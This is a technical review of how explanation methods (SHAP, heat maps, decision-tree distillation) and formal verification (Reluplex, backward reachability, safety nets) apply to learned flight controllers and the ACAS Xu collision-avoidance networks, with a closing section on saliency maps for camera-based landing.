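In a simple invented law, u = 2e + 0.5a, u is the elevator command, e is a tracking error and a is the angle of attack, all in degrees. In the background data, e averages 0 and a averages 4, so the baseline command is 2 degrees. The aircraft now has e = 1.5 and a = 6, and the law gives a command of 6 degrees. If SHAP fills in e first, the command rises from 2 to 5, and adding a raises it to 6. If SHAP fills in a first, the command rises from 2 to 3, and adding e raises it to 6. In either order, e contributes 3 degrees and a contributes 1, which add to the baseline of 2 to give 6.

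For any linear law, an input's share is its gain multiplied by its distance from the background average. Here, the share of a is 0.5 × (6 − 4) = 1. If an engineer plots the share against the input over many flight states, the points form a straight line whose slope is the gain. This makes SHAP attractive for flight control, because an engineer could in principle use it to recover gains like those in a conventional controller from a network that has no explicit gains.

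One of van Zijl's explanations, for a moment late in training, has the same form. The baseline was 0.184 degrees, measured from the elevator's trim position (the setting that holds the aircraft steady). Pitch rate contributed −0.476 degrees, pitch angle +0.284, angle of attack −0.062 and tracking error +0.046, bringing the total to −0.024. The elevator was almost at trim only because larger contributions in opposite directions had cancelled out, which nobody could have learned from the command alone.

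### Explaining weights that keep changing

SHAP explains one fixed function, but this controller becomes a slightly different function after every update. Van Zijl therefore wrote an algorithm to find stretches of flight in which the weights barely move. It starts a new stretch whenever any weight has drifted by more than a set amount, here 5 per cent of the range the weights cover, and discards stretches shorter than 200 samples, or four seconds. For each remaining stretch, it applies SHAP to a fixed copy of the network with the weights from the stretch's midpoint. The algorithm found eight stretches for the elevator, covering 77 per cent of the flight, and sixteen for the ailerons and rudder, covering 68 per cent. The method leaves the rest of the flight unexplained, including the periods when the controller was changing fastest.

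Within each stretch, every plot of share against input was a straight line, so Van Zijl could write the elevator controller as four gains, one for each input. Van Zijl thinks the plots were straight probably because the network and the task were simple. The gains on pitch rate and tracking error stayed much the same throughout the flight, while those on angle of attack and pitch angle changed.

The linear law matched the frozen network exactly, so SHAP had described that network correctly. But the frozen network did not always match the elevator's real movements, because the real controller's weights had kept changing. When van Zijl cut the flight into pieces of 0.4 seconds, coverage rose above 99 per cent and the overall match improved, although local errors remained. This made the explanation more faithful but harder to understand, because there were now 640 pieces, too many for anyone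 to read on the same plots.

### Close to the stall

Ordinary flight is an easy case because the aircraft responds almost linearly. De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen tested whether the controller would still learn linear laws when the aircraft responded nonlinearly, using three tasks at an altitude of 2,000 metres. In two of them, the aircraft followed an oscillating pitch-rate command at 58 and 56 metres per second, just above its stall speed of about 55. In the third, it followed a roll-rate command at 90 metres per second while flying partly sideways, at 13 degrees of sideslip. They could not test a larger angle because 14 degrees needed slightly more rudder than the aircraft had.

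Training took 500 to 1,000 seconds, compared with about 60 in ordinary flight, and the slower of the two pitch tasks failed about half the time. For each task, the researchers picked a period in which no weight varied by more than 10 per cent of the largest weight, a threshold they call "rather arbitrary". They froze the network at the midpoint of that period and ran SHAP with 200 background states. To their surprise, all the plots again showed straight lines.

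They then rebuilt the controllers from the slopes of those lines and fed them the recorded flight states. The rebuilt aileron and rudder commands were close to the real ones, but both elevator reconstructions failed, so the plots alone would have given an inaccurate account of the controller. For the faster pitch task, the rebuilt command had the right shape but the wrong values, except around stall recoveries. For the slower task, the rebuilt command lacked an extra oscillation present in the real elevator command.

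De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen suspected that the frozen weights were the source of the error. The weights had varied by less than 8 per cent in both pitch tasks, but near the stall even small changes could alter the command considerably. The researchers divided the faster task into ten pieces and one cycle of the slower task into six, and explained each piece separately. The slopes changed from piece to piece, especially for angle of attack and pitch angle, and the rebuilt commands followed the real ones much better. The laws curved slightly only during stall recoveries, when the aircraft's behaviour changed too suddenly for the weights to adapt in time.

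The researchers conclude that continually adjusting a simple linear law worked better for the controller than learning a complicated one, and they compare this to an extreme form of gain scheduling. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because nobody could look up this controller's gains before a flight. The gains depend on the controller's weights, which depend on everything that has happened since training began, so the gains could be different if the aircraft returned to the same speed, height and angle of attack a minute later.

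### Dependence on the background data

SHAP can miss a dangerous change to the invented law. Suppose someone adds a term that does nothing below an angle of attack of 14 degrees and commands full deflection above it. If the background data and the states to be explained all lie below 10 degrees, SHAP never runs the law above 14. The baseline is still 2, the shares are still 3 and 1, and the SHAP values for all other recorded states also stay the same, although the new law could crash the aircraft. The baseline and shares still add up exactly to the command, so checking their sum would not reveal the change.

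In van Zijl's 270-second flight, the angle of attack stayed at roughly 4 to 6 degrees, and the simulated aircraft stalls at 10 to 11. More samples from that flight would not show how the network behaves near a stall. De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen flew near a stall, but their data also have gaps. In the faster pitch task, the controller became unstable during the last 25 seconds and the elevator began to chatter. They analysed an earlier period, which was reasonable for their purpose because SHAP needs steady weights, but a safety assessor would probably want an explanation of the chatter more than of anything else in the run.

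The background data also affect the explanations of states that SHAP does cover. Suppose the background comes from slower flight, with an average angle of attack of 8 degrees. The baseline for the invented law rises to 4, and the share for an angle of attack of 6 degrees becomes −1, so that 4 + 3 − 1 = 6. The law and the aircraft's state are the same, but the angle of attack now appears to reduce the command. Both explanations are correct relative to their baselines, so an explanation is hard to interpret without its background data.

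An input that never varies has a share of zero, because it never departs from its average. In the sideslip task, the requested sideslip was a constant 13 degrees, so its SHAP value was always zero. De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen suggest that the controller had learned to manage without this input. That may be true, but SHAP would have given zero even if the network relied heavily on it. They could have tested this by changing the request to 12 degrees and running the frozen network again.

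### Inputs that move together

Many inputs in flight data are related. In level flight, for example, pitch angle equals angle of attack. If pitch angle is added to the invented law as a third input that the law ignores, the method used so far still gives angle of attack its share of 1 and gives pitch angle 0. These shares correctly reflect what the law uses. But because the method fills gaps from the background regardless of the other inputs, it runs the law on combinations that never occur in level flight, such as a pitch angle of 6 with an angle of attack of 4. A trained network may respond to such combinations in ways that are irrelevant to real flight.

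The alternative is to fill gaps only with values consistent with the known inputs. A pitch angle of 6 degrees then implies an angle of attack of 6 degrees, and each input receives half a degree of credit, even though the control law uses only one of them. Beechey and colleagues mostly prefer this conditional approach because they think a policy's response to an impossible state can't be interpreted. The first approach seems more useful to an engineer looking for an input that affects the elevator but shouldn't, provided the engineer also checks how unrealistic the combinations are.

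The choice of how to describe the inputs can reverse an explanation. Van Zijl found that when the nose was rising, the pitch-rate term pushed it up further, which looks destabilising. De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen found the opposite. Their flight conditions differed, but a simpler reason may be that van Zijl's plots use the pitch rate q and the error q − r, where r is the requested rate, while the later plots use q and r. For example, suppose an invented control law sets the elevator to −1 × q + 3 × (q − r), where positive elevator pushes the nose down, as in both studies. This can be rewritten as 2 × q − 3 × r, which gives identical commands, but the pitch-rate term now looks stabilising instead of destabilising. Van Zijl recognised that the larger gain on the error made the elevator's overall behaviour stabilising, but someone looking only at the pitch-rate plot could easily have missed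 this.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when inputs are strongly related, no ranking of them by importance can be faithful, stable and complete. In Van Zijl's flight, for example, the requested sideslip was always zero, so the sideslip angle and the sideslip error were the same number. One training run might produce a network that uses only the angle, and another a network that uses only the error, and both would fly identically. A faithful ranking has to put the two inputs in opposite orders for the two networks. A ranking that keeps the same order for both is wrong about at least one of them, and a ranking that ties the inputs is incomplete. The proof does not rule out a faithful ranking for a single frozen network, but a manufacturer that retrains its controller might see the ranking change although the aircraft flies exactly as before.

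*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a broader result about methods that, like SHAP, are complete and linear in Shapley's sense. Completeness means that the shares add up to the full difference from the baseline. For reasonably flexible models, including neural networks, such methods can do no better than random guessing at some questions about a model's behaviour, such as whether the elevator command would go up or down if the angle of attack rose slightly. For example, SHAP gives the same shares for two control laws that agree at 6 degrees and at every angle in the background data, even if the command rises just above 6 degrees under one law and falls under the other.

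The theorem shows only that these methods can fail. They worked well on van Zijl's frozen networks, which were almost linear, but van Zijl knew this only after comparing the linear law with the network. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first stating the question precisely. They find that running the model repeatedly can then answer it better than many complex attribution methods. Here, an engineer could run the controller at 6.1 degrees and see what the elevator does.

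### Explaining outcomes as well as actions

The Delft studies explain the elevator's movements, but pilots and regulators care more about what happens to the aircraft. In the faster pitch task near the stall, the aircraft stalled several times and recovered. SHAP can divide each elevator command during a recovery among the controller's inputs, but it does not show whether those commands caused the recovery. De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen found that the aircraft recovered in much the same way under a very simple conventional controller, and concluded that its natural stability was probably responsible.

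Beechey and colleagues formally separate the two questions, explaining behaviour by dividing up the action and outcomes by dividing up the expected future reward. In their example, a self-driving car follows road signs. At the first junction, a sign points right and the car turns right, but the left-hand road is equally short. The sign gets credit for the turn but none for the outcome, because the car would have arrived just as soon without it. At the second junction, a wrong turn takes the car off the map. The expected reward is 9 with the sign and 4 without it, when the car chooses at random, so the sign's direction gets a credit of 5 for the outcome.

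To calculate this, they hide some of the inputs in one state, let the policy act on the rest, and assume it has all the inputs in every other state. This suits a road junction better than a flight controller, because the Delft controller acts 50 times a second. Hiding the angle of attack in one state would usually affect only a fiftieth of a second of flight and barely change the outcome. Explaining a stall recovery would require hiding it for the whole manoeuvre. Their theory of behaviour extends to continuous commands such as elevator angles, but they give no worked example of one.

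They also treat predictions of future reward as a separate thing to explain. In the Delft controller, the critic would be the natural target. De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen suggest examining it to find out what the controller valued during training. This might help with a limitation van Zijl acknowledges, that SHAP on the actor explains what the controller does but not why. Reward decomposition is another way to explain why.

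Computation is another obstacle, because exact Shapley values require every combination of inputs and each extra input doubles the number. The elevator network's four inputs give 16 combinations, but thirty inputs would give more than a billion. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) instead trains another network to estimate the shares for all states at once, and updates it as the policy changes. This might avoid having to search for steady weights. However, an engineer would then be relying on one trained network to explain another, and would have to check how far the explaining network lagged behind a controller that changes 50 times a second.

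### Measuring how the aircraft handles

Aviation already has a way to judge a flight controller without looking inside it. Handling qualities describe how an aircraft responds to a pilot's inputs, and military standards grade them from Level 1, where pilot workload is lowest, to Level 3. Jansen and van Kampen (2025), in *Longitudinal Handling Qualities Evaluation for Soft Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Flight Control*, applied these standards to a learned pitch controller for a simulated Citation. Soft actor-critic trains the controller in a simulator before flight. The network is larger than the earlier one, with two layers of 64 neurons, and de Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen report early signs that controllers of this type learn control laws that are much less linear. SHAP plots of this controller might therefore be harder to read.

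The main measure is the control anticipation parameter, which is the pitch acceleration just after the pilot moves the stick divided by the extra load factor, in g, once the response has settled. Suppose that at 90 metres per second the aircraft settles at a pitch rate of 2 degrees per second, which adds about 0.32 g. If the initial acceleration was 0.2 radians per second squared, the parameter is 0.2 / 0.32, or about 0.6, well within Level 1. The aircraft feels sluggish if the parameter is too low and twitchy if it is too high, and either can lead pilots to overcorrect and make the aircraft oscillate. The standards also set limits for several other measures.

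| Measure | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Control anticipation parameter (rad/s² per g) | 0.28 to 3.42 | 0.15 to 9.85 |
| Damping ratio | 0.35 to 1.3 | 0.25 to 2.0 |
| Natural frequency (rad/s) | at least 1.0 | at least 0.6 |
| Time delay (seconds) | under 0.1 | under 0.2 |

The damping ratio describes how quickly pitch oscillations die away, and the natural frequency describes how fast they are. In *Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control*, the thesis behind the study, Jansen (2024) explains how to get these figures from a neural network. Jansen approximated the controller by a linear one around a steady flight condition, joined it to a linear model of the aircraft, and fitted a simple standard model to the whole system's response. The fit is valid only if any remaining error is too small for a pilot to notice.

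Jansen trained two versions, one with an added penalty for abrupt changes in command. Over 76 training runs, 26 per cent produced an acceptable controller without the penalty and 53 per cent with it. In a simulated test, a successful controller trained without the penalty had a slightly lower tracking error than an aggressive conventional controller (0.95 against 1.27 per cent), but the learned controller sometimes moved the elevator as fast as the hardware allowed. The smoother version, trained with the penalty, had an error of 3.53 per cent. Jansen and van Kampen report Level 1 handling in every condition they tested, including other flight conditions, shifts in the aircraft's centre of gravity and biased sensors. In *Nonlinear adaptive longitudinal controller and flight qualities validation for a business aircraft*, Andrianantara, Ghazi and Botez (2026) also judged an adaptive controller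 by flight qualities, on the larger Citation X.

Unlike SHAP, these measurements cover the controller and the aircraft together. A network with reassuring attributions could still make the aircraft oscillate, and the damping ratio would show this. Control engineers also already accept limits for these measurements, whereas no standard sets an acceptable SHAP value for pitch rate. However, attributions might help the designer find which input is causing a poor damping ratio, which the ratio alone does not show.

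Both methods would miss the hidden term that commands full deflection above 14 degrees, because the linear approximation captures the controller's behaviour only near steady flight and the tests used modest pitch-rate requests. Level 1 results at ten flight conditions do not guarantee Level 1 at an eleventh, but a regulator can name that condition and require a test there with a clear criterion for passing.

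### Useful to designers, insufficient for certifiers

The Delft studies gave control engineers some practical information. In the sideslip task, the attributions suggested that the controller was concentrating on the roll rate and using the rudder in ways that could destabilise the aircraft in yaw. The yaw rate was slowly growing. De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen traced this to the reward, which did not include yaw rate, and warned that the growth could eventually cause problems. A designer can change the reward and retrain the controller. A designer would also want to investigate van Zijl's finding that the gain from roll angle to the ailerons changed sign during the flight. Van Zijl could not tell why this happened or whether it was useful.

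Neither study had control engineers use the explanations. Van Zijl lists this as a limitation and recommends experiments with experts. In such an experiment, researchers could plant a fault in the controller and measure whether engineers with SHAP plots find it sooner than engineers with only the flight recordings.

A certifier would need much more evidence than these explanations provide. The reconstructions compare the explanation with the network only on recorded flights, so they don't show how far the two could differ elsewhere in the operational design domain. Formal verification can cover every state in a stated range, but SHAP was not designed to do so. The attributions also don't show that the aircraft and controller are stable together, or that they will stay stable after the next weight update.

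Freezing the weights would make the controller easier to explain and would satisfy EASA's proposed ban on learning in operation. But near the stall, this controller worked by changing its control law in flight. A frozen copy would be a different controller and would need its own tests, because the learning version's successful flights would be poor evidence that the copy works.

Van Zijl also suggests using the linear relations that SHAP uncovered to design simple conventional controllers. An engineer could train the network in many flight conditions, read off the gains and put them in a table. A certifier could then trace and test the table like any other gain schedule. But because the neural network itself would not fly, the aircraft would lose the ability to adapt to damage, which made a learned controller attractive.

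## Explanation compared with proof in neural-network collision avoidance

The Delft researchers could check their explanations only against recorded flights, because nobody has written down the right elevator command for every state of a Citation. Collision avoidance allows a stricter comparison. ACAS Xu, a system that tells drones how to turn away from other aircraft, began as a huge table of scores for possible manoeuvres, and researchers later trained small neural networks to imitate it. Engineers can plot what the networks do, and the networks are small enough for computer scientists to prove properties of them.

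### From a table of scores to 45 networks

Large airliners carry a collision-warning system that the ACAS X family is planned to replace. ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. Its designers modelled encounters between two aircraft as a chain of states with uncertain outcomes. They used dynamic programming, which works backwards from those outcomes, to score every manoeuvre in every state. A manoeuvre scores well if it keeps the risk of collision low without needless alerts.

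Seven values describe an encounter: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its bearing from the drone's nose, its heading relative to the drone's, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. For an intruder 10,000 feet ahead, flying straight at the drone at the same height, the bearing is 0 degrees, the relative heading is 180 degrees and the time is 0. Once a second, the system issues whichever of five advisories has the best score: clear of conflict (no turn required), weak left or weak right (a turn at 1.5 degrees per second), and strong left or strong right (3 degrees per second).

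The full table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Designers reduced it to 120 million states, but with five scores for each state it still needed more than 2 gigabytes. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) estimated that anything under 120 megabytes would fit on existing certified hardware, and their networks needed 2.4 megabytes.

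The compression loses some information. When the researchers trained a network only to minimise the error in its scores, it often ranked a close second above the best advisory, and it agreed with the table on only 72 to 74 per cent of turns. A heavier penalty for underrating the best advisory or overrating the others raised agreement to between 90 and 94 per cent. In simulated encounters, the compressed system did better than the table on most measures, probably because a network gives smoother results between the table's entries. A disagreement with the table is therefore not always a mistake, but the agreement rate does not show which disagreements are dangerous.

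The researchers also split the job among 45 networks, one for each combination of nine time values and five previous advisories. Each network takes the other five values as inputs and produces five scores. Between the inputs and the scores are 300 rectified linear units (ReLUs), artificial neurons that pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero.

### Reading a policy from a heat map

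The easiest way to inspect such a policy is to plot it. Julian and colleagues put the drone at the centre of a map and colour each point by the advisory the system would issue if the intruder were there. An engineer can quickly spot a stray patch of "strong left" in a region of "strong right". The map uses no separate model, so each point's colour shows exactly what the system would advise.

But the map varies only the two values that give the intruder's position and keeps the other five fixed. Checking just ten relative headings and ten speeds for each aircraft, with all nine time values and all five previous advisories, would require 45,000 maps. Each map also shows only sampled points, and Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) warn in *Reluplex* that a wrong advisory, possibly one leading to a collision, could lie between them.

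Researchers can include more situations in one map by averaging over the values they do not plot. *Policy Analysis of Safe Vertical Manoeuvring using Reinforcement Learning* (Groot, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) does this for simulated drones that climb and descend through layers of city traffic. The drones had to stay 50 metres from other aircraft horizontally or 25 feet vertically. They earned a reward of 1 for reaching the right layer and −1 for coming too close to another aircraft. The researchers trained four versions, which could change vertical speed only, vertical and horizontal speed, horizontal speed and heading, or all three. Their maps plot the average action against the time until another aircraft's closest approach and its distance at that point.

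The map for the version that controlled only vertical speed has a sharp line at 50 metres, so the drone changed its behaviour when it predicted a conflict. The maps for the other versions have no such line. Those versions manoeuvred even when the other aircraft was going to pass at a safe distance, although the reward did not directly encourage this.

Groot and colleagues interpret this as prevention, and other results support them. They compared the drones with a conventional algorithm that acts only when it predicts a conflict. The version controlling horizontal speed and heading came too close to other aircraft less often than the algorithm did. Yet once conflicts arose, 0.33 per cent of them ended with the aircraft too close, compared with 0.15 per cent for the algorithm, so the drones' advantage must have come from getting into fewer conflicts. They suggest adding preventive manoeuvres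 to conventional algorithms, which engineers can already explain.

Averaging also hides information. Left and right turns would cancel out, so the researchers plotted the size of each turn without its direction. As a result, a drone that turned the wrong way would look the same as one that turned the right way. Each point also averages situations in which the remaining traffic was in different places. The map for the version with all three controls was nearly uniform. Groot and colleagues suggest that the drone may have combined small changes skilfully, or that it may never have learned a clear policy.

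### Copying a network into a decision tree

A decision tree keeps individual cases separate. It asks a series of questions, such as whether the intruder is within 12,000 feet and whether it is to the left, until it reaches a leaf that specifies an action. To distil a network into a tree, researchers run the network on many states, record what it does, and fit a tree that reproduces those choices. They measure fidelity on states they did not use for fitting:

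fidelity = (states where tree and network choose the same action) / (all states tested)

A small decision tree cannot reproduce the ACAS Xu policy accurately. Julian and colleagues fitted trees directly to the score table, and even trees of up to 100 megabytes gave the wrong advisory in more than 6 per cent of states.

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, did better on a simpler task. Their simulated drones exchange messages while searching a grid of 20 by 20 cells for three targets. Trees fitted to the drones' raw observations had a fidelity of only 78.2 per cent. The researchers then designed 50 more informative inputs, such as the distance to the nearest target, and a tree using them reached 97.9 per cent with about 1,800 questions. A deeper tree with about 4,200 questions reached 98.3 per cent.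 Both trees are too large for anyone to read in full, and the researchers suggest that auditors extract the 8 to 15 questions around the leaves most likely to lead to a collision.

Computers can analyse a large tree more easily than a network. Farooq and Iqbal used a model checker, a program that calculates how likely an event is across all the paths a model can take. For five drones following the trees, it put the probability of a collision at 0.3 per cent, below their limit of 1 per cent. (Even this figure relies on estimates of how neighbouring drones behave.) They then worked out what it guarantees about the networks:

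collision probability (network) ≤ collision probability (tree) + steps × disagreement rate

With 200 steps and a disagreement rate of 2.1 per cent, the upper limit on the probability of a collision is 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2. No probability can exceed 1, so this limit guarantees nothing. It is so high because the tree and the network can disagree at any of the 200 steps, and in the worst case a single disagreement causes a collision. The researchers therefore simulated the networks directly and found collisions in 0.2 per cent of runs. This result is reassuring, but the simulation did not require a tree.

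A proof about a decision tree covers the aircraft only if the tree itself controls it. Some researchers favour readable policies from the start partly for this reason, but a tree may fly worse than the network it copies. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) distilled networks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves. The trees matched the networks on most simple control tasks but earned less than 60 per cent of the networks' reward on two simulated running and walking tasks. On a simulated moon landing, a tree with 1,024 leaves earned 90 per cent of the network's reward, and one pruned to 32 leaves earned 78 per cent. The researchers did not test whether people found the smaller trees easier to understand.

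### Proving a property of a network

Formal verification can analyse the network itself. Katz and colleagues started with statements that ought to be true of ACAS Xu, for example that the system never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the drone. In the networks they analysed, the lowest score is the best, so the statement becomes:

for every encounter x in D, s_COC(x) > min[ s_WL(x), s_WR(x), s_SL(x), s_SR(x) ]

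D is the set of such encounters, defined by a range for each of the five inputs. Each s is the score of one advisory: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. The inequality means that at least one turn always scores better than clear of conflict. Their program, Reluplex, searches D for an encounter that breaks this rule. If it proves there are none, the rule holds for all of D, including the infinitely many encounters between any two test points.

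A tiny invented network shows how this works. Suppose it calculates how far turning beats carrying on, from the intruder's distance d in thousands of feet:

margin = 3 − max(0, d − 1) − 2 × max(0, d − 5)

Each "max" is one ReLU. The aim is to prove that the margin is positive for every distance from 0 to 2. In this range d − 5 is always negative, so the second ReLU gives zero and the program can ignore it. The first ReLU can give zero or a positive number, so the program splits the problem into two cases. If d is at most 1, the margin is 3. If d is between 1 and 2, the margin is 4 − d, which is at least 2. Both cases are linear and the margin is positive in each, which proves the property. If the range went up to 6, the program could return d = 6 as a counterexample, because the margin there is −4.

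Splitting on all 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network would produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids checking most of them. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables, lets them be temporarily inconsistent while it searches for a solution, and then repairs the mismatch. It splits a ReLU into two cases only after repairing it five times. Each split also narrows the possible values elsewhere in the network. Katz and colleagues often found that after they split about a tenth of the ReLUs, the rest needed no splitting.

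They tested ten properties, including these:

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores better than a set threshold | Proved for 41 networks, ran out of time on 4 |
| Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" is never the worst choice | Proved for 1 network, refuted for 35 |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks tested |
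| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | Proved for the 1 network tested |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | Ran out of time on the 1 network tested |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again | Refuted for the 1 network tested |

The last refutation exposed a real error. Reluplex found an encounter in which the network's output differed from the table's, confirming a problem already seen in simulations, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. The 35 refutations in the second row were harmless. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, so after a turn they may rate "clear of conflict" worst even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues decided that this was acceptable. The property was too strict, but recognising that required people who understood the system.

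Neither SHAP nor a heat map could have supplied the proofs in the third row, because they cover only the encounters examined, not those in between. A refutation, unlike an attribution, gives the engineer a specific encounter to run in a simulator and test again after retraining. It does not explain why the network went wrong, but an attribution for that encounter might help explain the error.

### Proofs about whole encounters

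Each of these properties concerns a single advisory. Avoiding a collision takes a series of advisories, one per second, and the drone's position changes after each. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove that the networks and the aircraft together are safe.

The model makes the problem easy for the networks by assuming that the sensors are perfect, the drone follows every advisory immediately, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies in a straight line. An encounter begins with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart. It counts as unsafe if they come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation.

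Bak and Tran's method works backwards from the unsafe situations, which they divided into about 1.27 million small groups. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier under each possible advisory, then ran the networks there to check whether the networks would have issued that advisory. If so, they went back another second. The system is safe if every trail ends before reaching a starting position, but if any trail reaches one, the system can produce a collision.

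To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before running the networks. Rounding slightly changes the system, so they replayed each collision they found on the original networks without it. Within a minute, they had found collisions that also occurred without rounding. In one, the networks advised a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the drone was too slow to get clear. A proof that the networks always advise a turn would not have revealed this problem.

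Another collision is more worrying because it would not have happened without the system. The intruder was approaching from behind, and the drone was already moving away from its path when the networks turned it back. A third collision came a few seconds after the advisory switched from weak left to strong right. The switch happened as the intruder's bearing passed directly behind the drone and the number representing it jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran found this jump by reading the record of the encounter line by line, and they think it is a likely cause. An engineer can fix that kind of fault.

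Random testing would have struggled to find some of these cases. Bak and Tran simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters under the same assumptions. With both aircraft at the same height, each batch contained about 17 collisions. When the aircraft began with some vertical separation and were losing it, a batch contained 0.07 collisions on average, or roughly one in 21 million encounters. In these encounters the fastest drone to collide was flying at 343 feet per second, whereas the backward method found a collision at 964 feet per second.

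The researchers did prove safety for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but that is faster than airliners cruise, so the result is little use for most drones. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. It applies only to the version of the network that rounds its inputs, so a manufacturer who wanted to rely on it would have to fly that version, as with the decision tree.

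The results do not show that ACAS Xu itself is unsafe. The networks are an early prototype, and the researchers did not run the same analysis on the original table. Some of the collisions may come from the table's own logic and others from compressing it into networks.

### Falling back on a trusted table

If the table is trustworthy, engineers can use it to correct the network. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) compared networks with their tables at every grid point and stored the table's advisory wherever the two disagreed. In flight, the software rounds the current state to the nearest grid point and uses the correction stored there, if there is one. Otherwise, it runs the network. The combination matches the table at every grid point however badly the network was trained, although a worse network requires more stored corrections.

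They tested the idea on HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source systems modelled on early ACAS X prototypes. HCAS gives advisories to turn, and VCAS gives advisories to climb or descend.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Grid points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

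Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the 4 gigabytes or more that ACAS X would need as a plain table. The comparison is generous to the safety nets, because HCAS and VCAS are much smaller problems than ACAS X. HCAS has about 2.2 million grid points and VCAS about 36 million. A plain list with one byte for the advisory at each point would take about 2 megabytes for HCAS and 35 for VCAS, less than either safety net, and would give identical advice. The researchers expect better encoding to shrink the VCAS version to about 20 megabytes.

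Safety nets would be more useful at full scale. HCAS assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second, but the ACAS Xu standard covers speeds up to 600 knots. The researchers estimate that the full range would need about 1.2 billion grid points, compared with 53,792 in HCAS. Even at one byte each, these points would not fit in the 512 megabytes of memory in a current flight computer. The researchers do not know how large a full safety net would be, only that it would be considerably larger than theirs.

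For a certifier, the method has a clear advantage over explanation because nobody has to understand the network. The table serves as the requirement, and the developer checks the software against every entry. Christensen and colleagues argue that this satisfies several of EASA's learning-assurance objectives, including the one on how well a model performs beyond its training data.

But the guarantee holds only at the grid points, which can be far apart. HCAS has a grid point every 9 degrees of bearing and, at long range, every 5,000 to 8,000 feet. An earlier safety net by Damour and colleagues instead used verification tools to check whole regions between the points, though only for one pair of speeds and aircraft at the same height. Both designs also enforce the table's mistakes, including any entry that would turn a drone back into an intruder's path.

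### The limits of proof

Verification becomes harder very quickly as networks grow. Katz and colleagues showed that checking even simple properties of a ReLU network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The first property in their table took more than four and a half days of computing for networks with only five inputs, while a camera image has many thousands. Researchers are trying to extend their method to networks that process images, for example in *Conv-Reluplex* (2026).

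Another weak point is that Reluplex rounds numbers as it calculates, because exact arithmetic would be too slow. Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding errors and corrected them when they grew too large, but they say this does not fully guarantee the results. Running a network at every grid point avoids the problem, but works only for networks with few inputs.

A proof also covers only the properties someone thought to specify. None of the ten properties states that the system never turns a drone back into the path of an aircraft behind it. Heat maps can help by revealing behaviour that nobody anticipated, such as the preventive manoeuvres that surprised Groot and colleagues. An engineer who notices odd behaviour on a map can turn it into a property and have a program check it for every encounter in a range.

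A proof also holds only under its model of the world. Bak and Tran assumed an intruder that never turns, so their proof for fast drones doesn't cover one that does. They also checked the distance between the aircraft only once a second. Two aircraft meeting head-on, each flying at 1,100 feet per second, get 2,200 feet closer between checks, enough to cross the whole 1,000-foot danger zone. Bak and Tran note that the method could be extended to cover the gaps. Simplifying assumptions matter less for a collision that disproves safety, because a system that fails even with perfect sensors and a predictable intruder already has a fault.

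A proof also covers only the stated operational design domain. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, say that descriptions of this domain are often incomplete for complex systems, because it is hard to know beforehand how conditions such as weather and speed affect each other. The input monitoring that EASA asks for could warn that an intruder is flying faster than the proof covers, but not that the intruder is about to turn.

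## Saliency maps for camera-based landing and taxiing

The kind of property that Reluplex proves is hard even to state for a network that takes camera images. A collision-avoidance network has five inputs, each with a meaning that an engineer can describe, whereas an image can have 200,000, none of which alone represents a runway. Nobody can write down the set of all images that contain one. Engineers who work on camera-based landing and taxiing often use saliency maps instead. A map that highlights a hangar rather than the runway may reveal a fault before the aircraft flies to an airport with no hangar. However, some popular methods produce convincing maps regardless of what the network has learned.

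### Daedalean's landing guidance and Boeing's TaxiNet

*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) describes a typical landing system. The first stage finds the runway and crops the image around it, the second locates features such as the runway's corners, and the third uses them to calculate the aircraft's position. If the crop cuts off a corner, the later stages cannot recover it.

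Most of this work takes place inside companies. *LARD* (2023), which introduced a public set of runway images, lists Airbus's ATTOL and Dragonfly demonstrators alongside Daedalean's landing guidance. Daedalean and EASA ran two joint projects called Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN). The first project's 2020 report used landing guidance as its example. The second project, which ended in 2021, covered explainability and used a network that detects other aircraft. Its findings appear in Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, the source of the example methods in EASA's concept paper.

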